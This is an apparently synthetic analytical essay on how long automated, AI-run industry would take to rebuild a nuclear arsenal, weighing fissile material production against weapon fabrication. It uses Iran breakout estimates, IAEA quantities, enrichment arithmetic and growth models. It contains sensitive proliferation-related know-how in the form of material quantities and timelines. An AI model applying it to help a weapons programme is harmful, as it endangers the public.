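# Fissile material production as the slow step in automated nuclear rearmament

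## What a nuclear weapon is made from and how breakout time is measured

Nuclear rearmament means rebuilding a nuclear arsenal after giving it up or losing it. A state that does this has to obtain fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a weapon. It then has to make that material into weapon cores, build the other parts, and decide whether to test the result before relying on it. Arms-control analysts have long tried to estimate how much time this takes, because that is the time other states have to respond.

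Most of those estimates are based on human engineers and ordinary construction schedules. They may not hold in an automated industry, where AI and robots do the mental and physical work of production, including building more robots and factories. Design and factory construction might then take little time, while some other step barely sped up. That slow step would determine when nuclear weapons returned, and whether they returned later than tanks, aircraft and other conventional arms. Identifying it requires some terms, most of them from nuclear inspectors and a few from project managers.

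### The two materials

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235). These are isotopes, variants of one element with different numbers of neutrons, and only U-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment plants raise the share of U-235, usually by spinning uranium in gas form through long chains of centrifuges. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5% U-235. Uranium with 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons-grade uranium has about 90%.

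Operators state the capacity of an enrichment plant in separative work units (SWU) per year. Eurostat's *Glossary:Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) defines the SWU as the standard measure of the effort needed to separate uranium's isotopes. The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that separation gets easier as the U-235 share rises, so most of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium has already been done by the time it is enriched to reactor fuel.

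Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor produces it by exposing uranium to neutrons, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. Holdren rates reprocessing as more demanding and more dangerous than enrichment, and harder to hide. The plutonium core of a modern nuclear weapon is called a pit, and the United States is now working to make pits in quantity again.

The usual figure for how much material makes one weapon comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive: 25 kg of U-235 in HEU, or 8 kg of plutonium. Both figures allow for losses in processing. George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading them as a minimum. The IAEA uses them to decide how often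 inspectors must visit a plant. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. Halving the IAEA's plutonium figure would mean roughly twice as many inspections from an agency that is short of money, so any change is politically charged. Even specialists confuse the two plutonium figures; the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives 4 kg as the IAEA's.

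The significant quantity suits a state building its first weapon. Established nuclear powers have built warheads with less material, as the Arms Control Association notes, and a rearming state may have kept its old designs and some of the people who knew them. Dividing such a state's stock by the significant quantity therefore probably underestimates how many weapons it could build.

### From ore to arsenal

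The Arms Control Association goes through what Iran would have to do after it had the material. With small changes the list fits any state:

1. Fissile material. The state mines or buys uranium and enriches it, or irradiates it in a reactor and separates the plutonium.
2. Cores. The material becomes metal, and the metal becomes pits or uranium cores.
3. Other parts and assembly. Most of this work needs no fissile material, so it can start on the first day.
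4. Proof that the weapon works. This means an explosive test, or whatever evidence the state's leaders will accept in place of one.
5. A delivery vehicle, most often a missile or an aircraft, and a weapon small enough to fit it.

Published durations for the middle of this list vary widely, largely because they start and end at different points. The IAEA estimates that plutonium or HEU already in metal form could be made into finished weapon components in 7 to 10 days. It allows one to three weeks for pure chemical compounds, one to three months for material still in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium below 20% enrichment. These times are short because the agency assumes that every necessary plant exists, the workers have rehearsed with substitute materials, and the non-nuclear parts have been built and tested. The estimates don't include final assembly.

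Estimates for an actual country are longer. Holdren, writing about Iran in May 2026, gives a range of a month to a year for making weapons once the country has the material. The IAEA's assumptions would fit a state whose plants had closed even less well, since it would have to build the plants first.

### What breakout time measures

Breakout time is the time from a decision to obtain nuclear weapons until there is enough fissile material for one. It does not include the time needed to make a usable weapon. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute points out that "breakout" also has a legal sense, in which a state breaks out of its commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement by which most states renounce nuclear weapons.

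Breakout time became prominent because of the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which the United States wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes a State Department official who found the figure helpful in "explaining the deal and selling it politically". Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official at the time, gave a more strategic reason, that a year left enough time to organise an international response.

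There are also technical reasons to measure breakout time only until a state has enough fissile material for a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, describes producing this material as arguably the hardest and most resource-intensive step. It is also the step outsiders can measure, since inspectors know how many centrifuges and how much uranium a declared plant holds. Work on cores and other parts is easier to hide. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, argue that nobody might detect this work until the state tested a weapon, so the practical way to prevent a weapon is to prevent the material from accumulating.

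That is a good argument for watching material, but breakout time does not forecast when a weapon will exist, and it depends heavily on what a state starts with. Albright and Burkhard calculate 2.2 months for Iran before the deal took effect, when it had over 18,000 centrifuges and 14 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. They calculate 12.4 months for the day the limits came into force, with 5,060 centrifuges running and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium in stock. If Iran also brought about 1,000 better centrifuges out of storage, the second estimate falls to seven or eight months. For a country with no stock and no plant, breakout time has to include construction.

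Rearmament time, the measure that matters here, is longer than breakout time. It runs from a decision to rearm until a stated number of usable weapons exists.

### Critical path and floor

Suppose someone is making bread and soup for dinner. The dough takes 15 minutes to mix, two hours to rise and 45 minutes to bake. The soup takes an hour, but the cook can make it while the dough rises, so dinner is ready in three hours. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, defines the critical path as the path of longest duration through a project's activities, which determines the earliest date the project can finish. Here the critical path is making the bread, so dinner would be ready ten minutes sooner if a machine mixed the dough in five minutes, but no sooner if a second cook halved the time for the soup.

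A step's floor is the part of its duration that more labour, machines or money cannot shorten. If bread dough takes two hours to rise, extra cooks will not make it rise sooner. But a floor applies only to a particular method, and soda bread needs no rising. So anyone who claims that a step in weapons production has a floor needs to show both that extra resources would not shorten it and that no quicker method could replace it.

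Iran is a real example of a critical path. When negotiators concluded the 2015 deal, US intelligence agencies thought Iran would need about a year for the weapon work, and the deal's limits kept the fissile material at least a year away. Iran could do both in parallel, so the total was also about a year, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its October 2026 update. By March 2022, Iran could produce the material some fifty times faster, in as little as one week. On these estimates, its first weapon was still about a year away because the weapon work would take just as long as before.

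(The overlap cannot be complete, since nobody can shape a core from material that does not exist yet. For a state that has prepared everything else, the IAEA's conversion times suggest that the remainder is a matter of weeks.)

Other estimates follow the same pattern, with different numbers. The Arms Control Association estimated in 2026 that, before the air strikes of June 2025, Iran could have had material for several bombs within a week and warheads probably within six months. *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, gives US intelligence estimates from before and after those strikes of the total time Iran would need to build a weapon.

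| Situation | Material for one weapon | A finished weapon | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under the 2015 deal | At least a year | About a year | Congressional Research Service |
| June 2020, leaked Israeli assessment | Six months | About two years | Arms Control Association |
| Spring 2022, US officials | As little as a week | About a year | Congressional Research Service |
| Just before June 2025 | Within a week | Within six months | Arms Control Association |
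| Just before June 2025, US intelligence | Not given | Three to six months | The Express Tribune |
| After June 2025, US intelligence | Not given | Nine months to a year | The Express Tribune |

These are estimates by outsiders, and the assumptions behind them are mostly secret. Still, from 2020 on, weapon work rather than material production determined how soon Iran could have a bomb, because it had plenty of enriched uranium but had never built one. A former nuclear power could easily have the knowledge but no material, and its timeline would then depend on the enrichment plant or the reactor.

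### Delay and rate of output

Automation can shorten a task, for example if AI finishes in a day a design that used to take a year. It can also run many copies of a task at once, which raises yearly output but doesn't produce the first unit any sooner. With twenty ovens and twenty bowls of dough, a baker gets twenty loaves, but the first still takes three hours.

A line of arithmetic makes the difference plain. If the first weapon arrives after a delay of *D* years and the rest follow at *r* per year, weapon number *n* arrives after

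*D* + (*n* − 1) / *r* years.

A hypothetical programme that takes one year to produce its first weapon and then makes 12 a year would finish its hundredth after nine and a quarter years. With ten times as many production lines, it would finish the hundredth in under two years, but the first would still take one year. Halving the initial delay instead would bring every weapon forward by six months, which is half the wait for the first weapon but only about 5% of the wait for the hundredth.

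Enrichment is an important exception, because many centrifuges can share the work of producing one weapon's worth of material. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, published shortly before the 2015 deal, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated that Iran's 9,000 or so working centrifuges would have needed six to seven months to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium. If Iran had also switched on the other 9,000 it owned, the time would have dropped to about three months. Henderson, at the Washington Institute, relies on the same property to convert yearly output into breakout time, so a plant that could in theory make 12 significant quantities a year has a breakout time of one month.

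Both calculations assume that the centrifuges are already built. Adding more would shorten the time spent on separative work, but not the time needed to prepare the plant before enrichment. One of Albright and Burkhard's estimates includes about two-thirds of a month of preparation for a country that already has its plants. A country that had to build them first would need far longer, and a large part of the dispute is over how much of that time automated construction could save.

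### The first weapon, the hundredth and a restored arsenal

A country can often make its first weapon faster by starting from a stock of low-enriched uranium, but that stock runs out. Albright and Burkhard expected a second 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium to take Iran less time than the first, since it would be adding centrifuges throughout. This held only if Iran had enough low-enriched uranium to feed them, and in February 2020 it did not have enough for two weapons. Once the stock is gone, a plant has to start from natural uranium. In Heinonen's Washington Institute paper, one significant quantity then takes about 5,000 SWU, and 9,000 of Iran's older centrifuges deliver at best about 9,000 SWU a year. At that rate, the first quantity is ready in under seven months and the hundredth after some 55 years. Producing a hundred in a reasonable time requires a much bigger plant, which depends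 more on industrial growth than on any single task.

An arsenal also needs weapons that its owner can deliver and has some reason to trust. In 2022 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* estimated that Iran would need no time for breakout, six months to get enough material for five weapons, up to six months to carry out an underground test or build a crude weapon, and a year or two to put nuclear weapons on ballistic missiles. The Arms Control Association thinks it highly improbable that Iran would leave the treaty for one untested bomb, which would be a weak deterrent. It also points out that getting enough material for several bombs would take longer.

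The leaders of a state that once had hundreds of warheads might settle for ten, or might not feel safe until they had most of the old number back on missiles. The rearmament time could differ by years between those two aims, even if the first weapon was finished on the same day.

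## The case that nuclear rearmament would stay slow

There are two reasons to expect nuclear rearmament to stay slow even if AI did all the design work. The first is that fissile material takes large plants and a lot of time to produce, and a better design does not remove the need for it. The second is that turning the material into weapons takes experienced workers and a functioning organisation, and a state that disarmed long ago may have neither. If an ally gave the state enough weapons-grade uranium for ten weapons, it could have them within months if material is the limit, but would still need years if fabrication and organisation are.

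Both arguments are compatible with AI making design fast. Even in the 1960s, designing a bomb did not require the resources of a great power. In the "Nth Country Experiment", a handful of young physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California set out in 1964 to design a bomb from unclassified sources alone, and they had a credible design in three years (National Security Archive, 2025). AI would presumably need much less time. But a state that once had an arsenal may still have tested designs in its files, which would leave little design time to save.

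### Fissile material as the limit

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) has the material argument with the most expert opinion behind it. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, funded the year-long study of what AI might do for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. Bajema and Zarka read the literature, interviewed specialists and sent out a survey of about 150 questions. They then held a workshop where people from government, universities and industry worked through near-term scenarios. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the survey's nuclear questions.

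Bajema and Zarka head their nuclear results "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". A programme that already has plants and people would run better with AI, which could help it simulate designs faster, predict equipment failures, manage suppliers and tune enrichment. Most respondents also expected modest gains from 3D printing and robots in making the non-nuclear parts, but doubted that either would help much with plutonium pits. AI cannot produce the uranium or plutonium, however, and Bajema and Zarka conclude that it does not significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a nuclear programme.

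Bajema and Zarka argue in part that machine learning needs a large amount of relevant data, and that governments keep the details of nuclear weapons classified. So they expect AI to help most where expertise and data already exist, and call it "an accelerator, not an equaliser". A former nuclear power's archives might hold the data a newcomer lacks, but Bajema and Zarka see limited use for AI in advanced nuclear states, because those states optimised their designs long ago. In both cases, AI helps mostly with design, where a rearming state needs the least help.

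The respondents know the subject. Bajema and Zarka chose people who advise governments because there is almost no historical record of AI in weapons programmes to study instead. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. On the nuclear questions, the published results give the view of "most respondents" without percentages, so the size of the dissenting minority is unclear. The remarks about chatbots inventing facts concern the models of 2025 and are probably the most out of date.

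The time horizon matters more. Bajema and Zarka looked five to ten years ahead and chose to leave out speculative scenarios, so they did not assume an automated industry. The point that AI cannot produce uranium is strong without such an industry, but much weaker with one. Software cannot produce steel either, but that does not imply that automated factories could not build tanks. If AI ran the mines and built and operated the enrichment plants, the material argument would need the further premise that these plants take longer to build and run than other plants.

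Bajema and Zarka think the existing barriers will remain until AI can work through capable robots. They write that AI's role could then expand dramatically, and they list shorter nuclear timelines among the possible effects of combining AI with robotics and 3D printing.

There is some support for the premise that fissile material production would stay slow. Better management can get more work out of the same centrifuges, but it cannot do much to reduce the roughly 5,000 separative work units (SWU) needed to produce each significant quantity of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium. The state has to build the enrichment capacity and then run it long enough to do that work. How quickly robots could build that capacity depends on construction, which surveys about software don't cover.

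Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, also expect fissile material to be the limiting factor, although they assume far more capable AI. They think that in the worst case AI systems could rival whole weapon-design teams within a few years. They study how well a state could hide a weapons programme from inspectors and intelligence agencies. They give one score, *P*, to the technologies that help a state build weapons unseen, and another, *D*, to the technologies that help others notice. For 2025 they set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so their "Relative Advantage Index", *P* − *D*, starts at −30, which favours detection.

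Detection improves in occasional steps, since governments tend to pay for it after a crisis. AI makes *P* grow smoothly, according to

*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5*e*^(−*gt*)),

where *t* is the number of years since 2025 and *g* is the rate of growth. The score rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at 120. Allison and Herzog try three speeds, in which capabilities initially double about every 36 months, every 25 months or every 7 months. Putting their growth rates into the formula gives scores of about 80, 101 and 120 after ten years. At the fastest speed, *P* passes 100 within three years and then has little room left to rise. They impose this ceiling because "throughput and material constraints bound capabilities", even for a state with superintelligent design aids.

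With ordinary improvements in detection and a constant rate of secret attempts, the model gives 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40 undetected attempts per decade at the three speeds. Raising the ceiling from 120 to 140 delays the levelling-off by two years and adds about 15% to the risk in the fastest case.

All of these results depend on assumed values. Nobody measured the 20, the 50 or the 120, and Allison and Herzog describe the index as "not intended as a predictive tool". The modellers set the ceiling themselves, so it is not evidence that a ceiling exists. It also limits how well a state can escape notice, not how fast it can build, so the score would matter little to a state that rearmed in the open, which Allison and Herzog call "sprinting". They also treat AI as a tool for human designers and leave out autonomous superintelligence. Their work therefore supports slow rearmament only as the considered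 judgement of two specialists who take rapid AI progress seriously and still expect fissile material to be the main constraint.

If they are right, then any state with a working enrichment or reprocessing plant should be close to a weapon. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said roughly this in 2006. Scott Sagan's *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010) quotes ElBaradei calling such countries "virtual nuclear weapon States" because they would need so little time for conversion. Greenpeace went further and claimed that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months, which is much too short an estimate if fabrication is hard.

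### Fabrication and organisation as the limit

Much of the case for slow fabrication depends on the idea of tacit knowledge, meaning what skilled workers can do but have not written down, and perhaps could not. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, can be put into words or symbols, stored in a file and sent to anyone. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes this distinction from the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who based a well-known argument about disarmament on it.

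MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of designers, and concluded that tacit knowledge was crucial to developing them. If design work stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would in an important, though qualified, sense have been uninvented. A state that wanted them back would have to reinvent part of the craft rather than simply copy the old weapons. The Independent published a version of the argument the same year, which described rearmament as possible but "much harder than commonly thought".

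Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, applies the idea to whole organisations. Ritchie describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, skills and institutions, held together partly by what people think the weapons mean, and thorough disarmament as taking that whole network apart. Rearming could therefore be very different for two states with identical archives if one closed its last plant five years ago and the other closed its last plant fifty years ago.

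Most of the historical cases come from Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Some are much stronger than others, so they are worth considering separately.

The Soviet Union had documents on the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took to invent it. Dennis infers that Soviet scientists had to recreate the Americans' tacit knowledge. But they also had to build an entire nuclear industry, so the delay is equally consistent with the argument that producing fissile material is the slow step.

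The Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952 as the second American weapons laboratory, is in one respect a cleaner case, because its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down and the country already had an industry producing fissile material. Their first two tests still failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. However, Livermore was trying to make weapons unlike the existing ones, with novel materials and techniques. A state rebuilding its old arsenal would be returning to designs it had made before.

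Pakistan is the nearest real case to the gift of uranium imagined above. According to press reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave Pakistan the blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough HEU for two. This seems to have done very little to speed up Pakistan's programme, since its staff still had to learn how to build a bomb. If the reports are accurate, the case is evidence against the view that material is the only limit. Still, nobody knows how long Pakistan would have taken without the gift, and governments sometimes have political reasons not to hurry.

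Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but will make it fail more often at the beginning, cost more and take longer. The American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level. The machinists and the people who assembled the weapons also had specialised skills. A state that copies a proven design needs few designers, but it still needs people or machines to make the parts.

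The two studies agree about material but disagree about whether AI could supply the missing skill. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can write down some of what experts know and suggest what to try when something goes wrong. They don't think it can replace an experienced technician's dexterity and judgement, at least until it works through capable robots. Allison and Herzog think AI may reduce the need for that experience quite soon, by guiding less experienced staff through the work. Neither study measured the effect. Bajema and Zarka report expert opinion, while Allison and Herzog extrapolate from the progress of language models in science and engineering.

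Dennis gives an example that supports the optimists. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, and now a laboratory just needs someone who can use it. The same happened with particle accelerators. The first builders of cyclotrons, an early type of accelerator, often needed to hire someone from the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it. Today companies can buy an accelerator for industrial use.

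In an automated industry, the date of the first weapon would depend on how long the first robot took to learn the necessary skills. Other robots could then presumably copy those skills at once, in nearly every trade, whereas each human designer needs ten years to learn. But copying would mainly raise the rate of output.

The time needed to organise a programme is harder to estimate. News of nuclear fission reached the United States around the start of 1939, but President Roosevelt gave the initial approval for a bomb programme only in October 1941. In between, Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, set up three National Academy of Sciences committees to consider whether a bomb was feasible. A rearming state would already know that a bomb works, and rearmament time is counted only from the leaders' decision. The state would still have to bring together AI specialists and nuclear engineers,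 who, Bajema and Zarka point out, rarely work in the same institutions and have different habits. Allison and Herzog think this is less of a problem, because commercial AI is so widespread that most states already have people who can use it. They compare this with Ukraine, whose drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone force.

### A schedule for a first weapon

The evidence so far shows that both material and fabrication can cause delay, but not how much each contributes. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) models the whole project for a poor state working in secret, from uranium ore to a small batch of weapons. The model has about 200 tasks, each with an estimate of the time, labour, energy and money required. The state can pay for faster production methods or move resources to urgent tasks, and the software then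 finds the earliest possible completion date.

| Case | Weeks to first batch | Years | Saving against base case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base resources | 338 | 6.5 | None |
| Doubled resources | 260 | 5 | 78 weeks (23%) |
| HEU already in hand | 208 | 4 | 130 weeks (38%) |

On these figures, producing fissile material takes less than 40% of the base schedule. A state that acquired finished HEU on the first day would still need four years, which suggests that the later steps are more than a formality.

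The 38% is only the time a state would save if it were given HEU. Producing the HEU may take much longer than that, because other work can go on at the same time. If bread takes three hours to make and soup takes one, and both are started together, dinner is ready two hours sooner if a neighbour brings the bread.

The results do imply that producing the HEU takes at least 130 weeks. A state could wait until it had its HEU and only then begin the 208-week schedule, yet the earliest finish in the model is week 338. Producing the HEU could take far longer than 130 weeks, even most of the 338, if the state did nearly all the other work in the meantime. Both chains of work are therefore long, but the schedule doesn't establish which is longer.

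Doubling the resources saves less than a quarter of the time. If every task had simply gone twice as fast, the project would have taken 169 weeks. Suppose instead that some of the work on the critical path takes half as long with doubled resources and the rest doesn't speed up at all. Call the first part *V* weeks and the second *F*. Then

*F* + *V* = 338 and *F* + *V*/2 = 260,

so *V* is 156 weeks and *F* is 182. On this assumption, unlimited resources would still leave a floor of three and a half years.

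That number is only a rough guide. The critical path can shift as resources grow, and real tasks don't divide so neatly. More importantly, the model covers adding workers and money, but AI might also make each worker faster. An engineer who thinks a hundred times as fast can very likely solve a problem sooner, even when adding a second engineer wouldn't halve the time. People must spend some of the 182 weeks reading, planning and waiting for one another, and the model's results don't separate this from time spent running machines.

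The Manhattan Project is a useful check. By Dennis's account it took a little under four years, although its scientists began without knowing that a bomb would work and had to invent the industry as they went. That is more than a year faster than the schedule with doubled resources. The obvious explanation is that the United States in wartime had vastly more than twice the resources of a poor state, and had less need to keep its plants small. (It is also close to the 182-week floor, but with such a crude calculation the agreement may be luck.)

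Estimates of the time needed once the HEU is in hand differ in a similar way. Harney and colleagues estimate four years, Holdren estimates a month to a year for Iran, and the IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days to make finished components. These estimates are compatible because the IAEA assumes working plants and rehearsed staff, while the poor state in Harney's schedule model has to create nearly everything. A former nuclear power could need any time between the IAEA's estimate and Harney's, depending on what it kept. The four-year estimate best fits a state that kept very little and has to hide its work.

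### Automated industry and the two limits

Automated industry would remove several of the conditions behind these estimates. The state would not be poor or short of workers. If it rearmed openly, it would not need to disguise its purchases or keep its plants small. Much of the evidence that rearmament would be slow would therefore no longer apply, though the reasoning would still hold.

The most durable part of that argument is that material production and weapon work run in parallel, so automation has to shorten both. In the schedule of Harney and colleagues, making all the weapon work instantaneous would still leave at least 130 weeks for the material, and having the material at the start would still leave 208 weeks for everything else. If robots could build an enrichment plant in a month, a state whose last core-maker retired decades ago would therefore gain less than expected. Even fully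 trained robots could not make cores until the uranium arrived.

Learning by trial also takes time that extra machines may not save. When a workshop makes an unfamiliar part, the staff inspect the result, find out what went wrong and try again. A thousand robots can make a thousand attempts at once, but they can't learn from an attempt before it ends. If getting a process right takes six rounds and each round takes a month, the work takes at least six months. Early in a programme, the shortage of fissile material to practise on also slows learning. Substitute materials help with rehearsal, and AI could reduce the number of rounds by simulating them first, but only as far as the simulations are accurate. Nobody has published a figure for how many rounds a robot workforce would need, so this argument gives a reason to expect a minimum time but no estimate of its length.

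The argument from trial and error applies to manufacturing in general, including aircraft factories. The growth models of automated industry, in which robots build ever more robots, also cover nuclear plants as much as any others. The case that nuclear weapons would come back later than conventional ones therefore needs a factor that slows nuclear work in particular.

Bajema and Zarka suggest that rearmament might stay slow because commercial firms drive most progress in AI, and their work overlaps with nuclear weapons much less than with chemistry or biology. Companies will pay to automate car plants and drug laboratories and will collect the data this requires. DNA copying was automated because many laboratories wanted to do it. There is no comparable market for making plutonium pits, so a rearming state would have to train its own robots to make them, possibly starting from incomplete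 records left by its last workers.

Allison and Herzog doubt that the lack of a market matters, because companies profit from training general-purpose models on all of science, and the ability carries over to fields the models weren't specifically trained in. This has described language models well, but it is much less certain to hold for robots handling a dangerous metal that very few people have ever worked with. The fabrication argument depends heavily on whether it does. The material argument is unaffected, because even a perfectly skilled robot would need a plant to produce the material, and production would take time.

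## The case that automated industry would remove the delay

A country today cannot usefully double its factories in a year, because it would have nobody to staff the new ones. If machines did all the work, including making more machines, this limit would disappear, presumably for enrichment plants and weapons workshops too.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives the fullest version of the argument. As Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, sets it out, it has four steps:

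1. AI that can do any job a person could do remotely can also control robots, since people already fly drones and perform surgery from a distance.
2. A robot has much the same parts as a car, so an economy with such AI can manufacture its own workers.
3. The economy can then put its output into more robots and factories, which produce still more output.
4. Growth depends on how long the whole stock of machines, buildings and power stations takes to produce a copy of itself.

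The idea is older than Binder's calculations. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman described a self-replicating industrial system that would grow like a biological population until it approached the limits of natural resources. Some living things double in days, so 80,000 Hours suggested that doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate for machines. The analogy shows that fast copying is physically possible, but it is weak evidence of how quickly steelworks could be copied.

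*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps by watching them through phone cameras and giving advice as they work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a twofold gain from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office staff moving into manual jobs. In the second, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. The third is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines might double in days or weeks.

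The AI-directed labour stage matters for rearmament because it needs no new robots. A state whose last core-makers had retired could still hire people and have AI guide them. But the tenfold estimate comes from comparing average workers and firms with the best ones in ordinary trades, so it isn't evidence that AI could guide a beginner through work that hardly anyone has done.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would initially take about a year to double. US manufacturing's annual value added is roughly half the value of its physical capital, so it would take about two years to reproduce that capital. Running factories day and night under better management could cut this to a year or less. In their second estimate, a humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and might supply about $240,000 of labour a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. They raise this to about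 a year because building factories quickly is expensive. They call the work a rough research note and are not very confident in its methods.

### Binder's growth calculations

In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder replaces these rules of thumb with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Binder combines these with other government tables on the equipment and buildings that industries hold, and how fast they wear out, to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

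Let *x* be the list of every industry's yearly output, and suppose that all industries grow at the same rate *g*. Their output then has to cover three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *Ax* is the material that production uses up, *Dx* is the capital that replaces what wears out, and *gBx* is the new capital needed for growth. The tables give *A*, *D* and *B*. Only one mix of industries satisfies the equation with every output positive, and its *g* is the fastest rate of growth the economy can sustain. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

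Suppose an economy has a single industry, in which a dollar of yearly output requires $1.50 of capital and uses up 40 cents in materials and wear. The remaining 60 cents buys new capital, so capital grows at a rate *g* of 0.6/1.5, or 0.4 a year. The doubling time is 0.693/*g*, or about 1.7 years.

Binder first assumes that labour is free, then adds the costs and delays that this assumption leaves out. The table gives the results for factories that run day and night except during maintenance.

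| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Also costlier mining and a shift from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Also construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Also household consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Robots are a small part of the cost, because Binder expects one to cost about $30,000 in mass production. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time before the later adjustments rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards.

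At a doubling time of 1.2 years, output grows tenfold in about four years, or roughly 3.3 doublings, and a hundredfold in about eight. If people consume enough to lengthen the doubling time to 2.2 years, tenfold growth takes a little over seven years.

A rearming state might not be the United States. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for other countries, using coarser data. At today's working hours, output would double in 1.3 years in the United States, 1.4 in Japan and 1.8 in Germany. Binder treats each country as a closed economy, which is a large simplification for a small state that imports its metals or uranium.

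All the main results assume current production methods. Better methods would speed up growth further, but Binder, posting as djbinder, told readers who asked that the research needed to create the AI and robot workers has to be finished first. The calculation therefore describes what happens after automation works and doesn't estimate when that will be.

### Several years to change the economy

Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries for this kind of growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of current US output but would make up 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and primary metals would have to rise from 0.6% to nearly 7%.

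In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest route from one mix to the other without lowering living standards. Machinery and metals can double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries, and Binder uses them as a proxy for the size of the economy. With plausible savings and construction delays, utilities first double in four to five years. If the country reinvests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

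On those figures, energy output quadruples in 6.6 years. Even if every later doubling took 1.2 years, a tenfold increase would take a little over eight years from full automation, twice as long as in the simple example.

The size of the initial investment makes surprisingly little difference. In a simpler model, an automated sector reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed investment *I* each year from the rest of the economy. After *t* years its capital is

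*K*(*t*) = (*I*/*g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1).

If *I* is 13% of GDP, total output doubles in about five years. If it is only 0.1%, the doubling takes about twelve.

A nuclear weapons programme could move ahead of this schedule because it needs only a small share of a large country's output, and the government could give it the first robots and machine tools. The time needed to automate the whole economy should therefore delay a nuclear programme less than it delays mass production of tanks or aircraft.

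### Objections to the forecast

Some tasks may resist automation. In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder breaks down the work that a self-reproducing economy would need. More than half of it either would disappear along with the human workers or can be done without a body. Another 6% is driving vehicles or operating machines, and 8% is inspecting and measuring. The remaining third is manual work that requires moving around, and about half of it takes place in factories, where automation is easiest.

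Binder guesses that existing robots could not do a few percent of tasks even with human-level AI controlling them. The hardest are routing floppy cables and working by feel out of view of any camera, especially in old plants designed for human hands. The reply is that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

That addresses the worry about quantity, but it helps less with a single project, where the critical path may include a job that only a few people can do. Extra workers won't shorten that job, and a state reopening an old nuclear plant could have many like it. But people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so some nuclear work already suits a machine with a competent operator.

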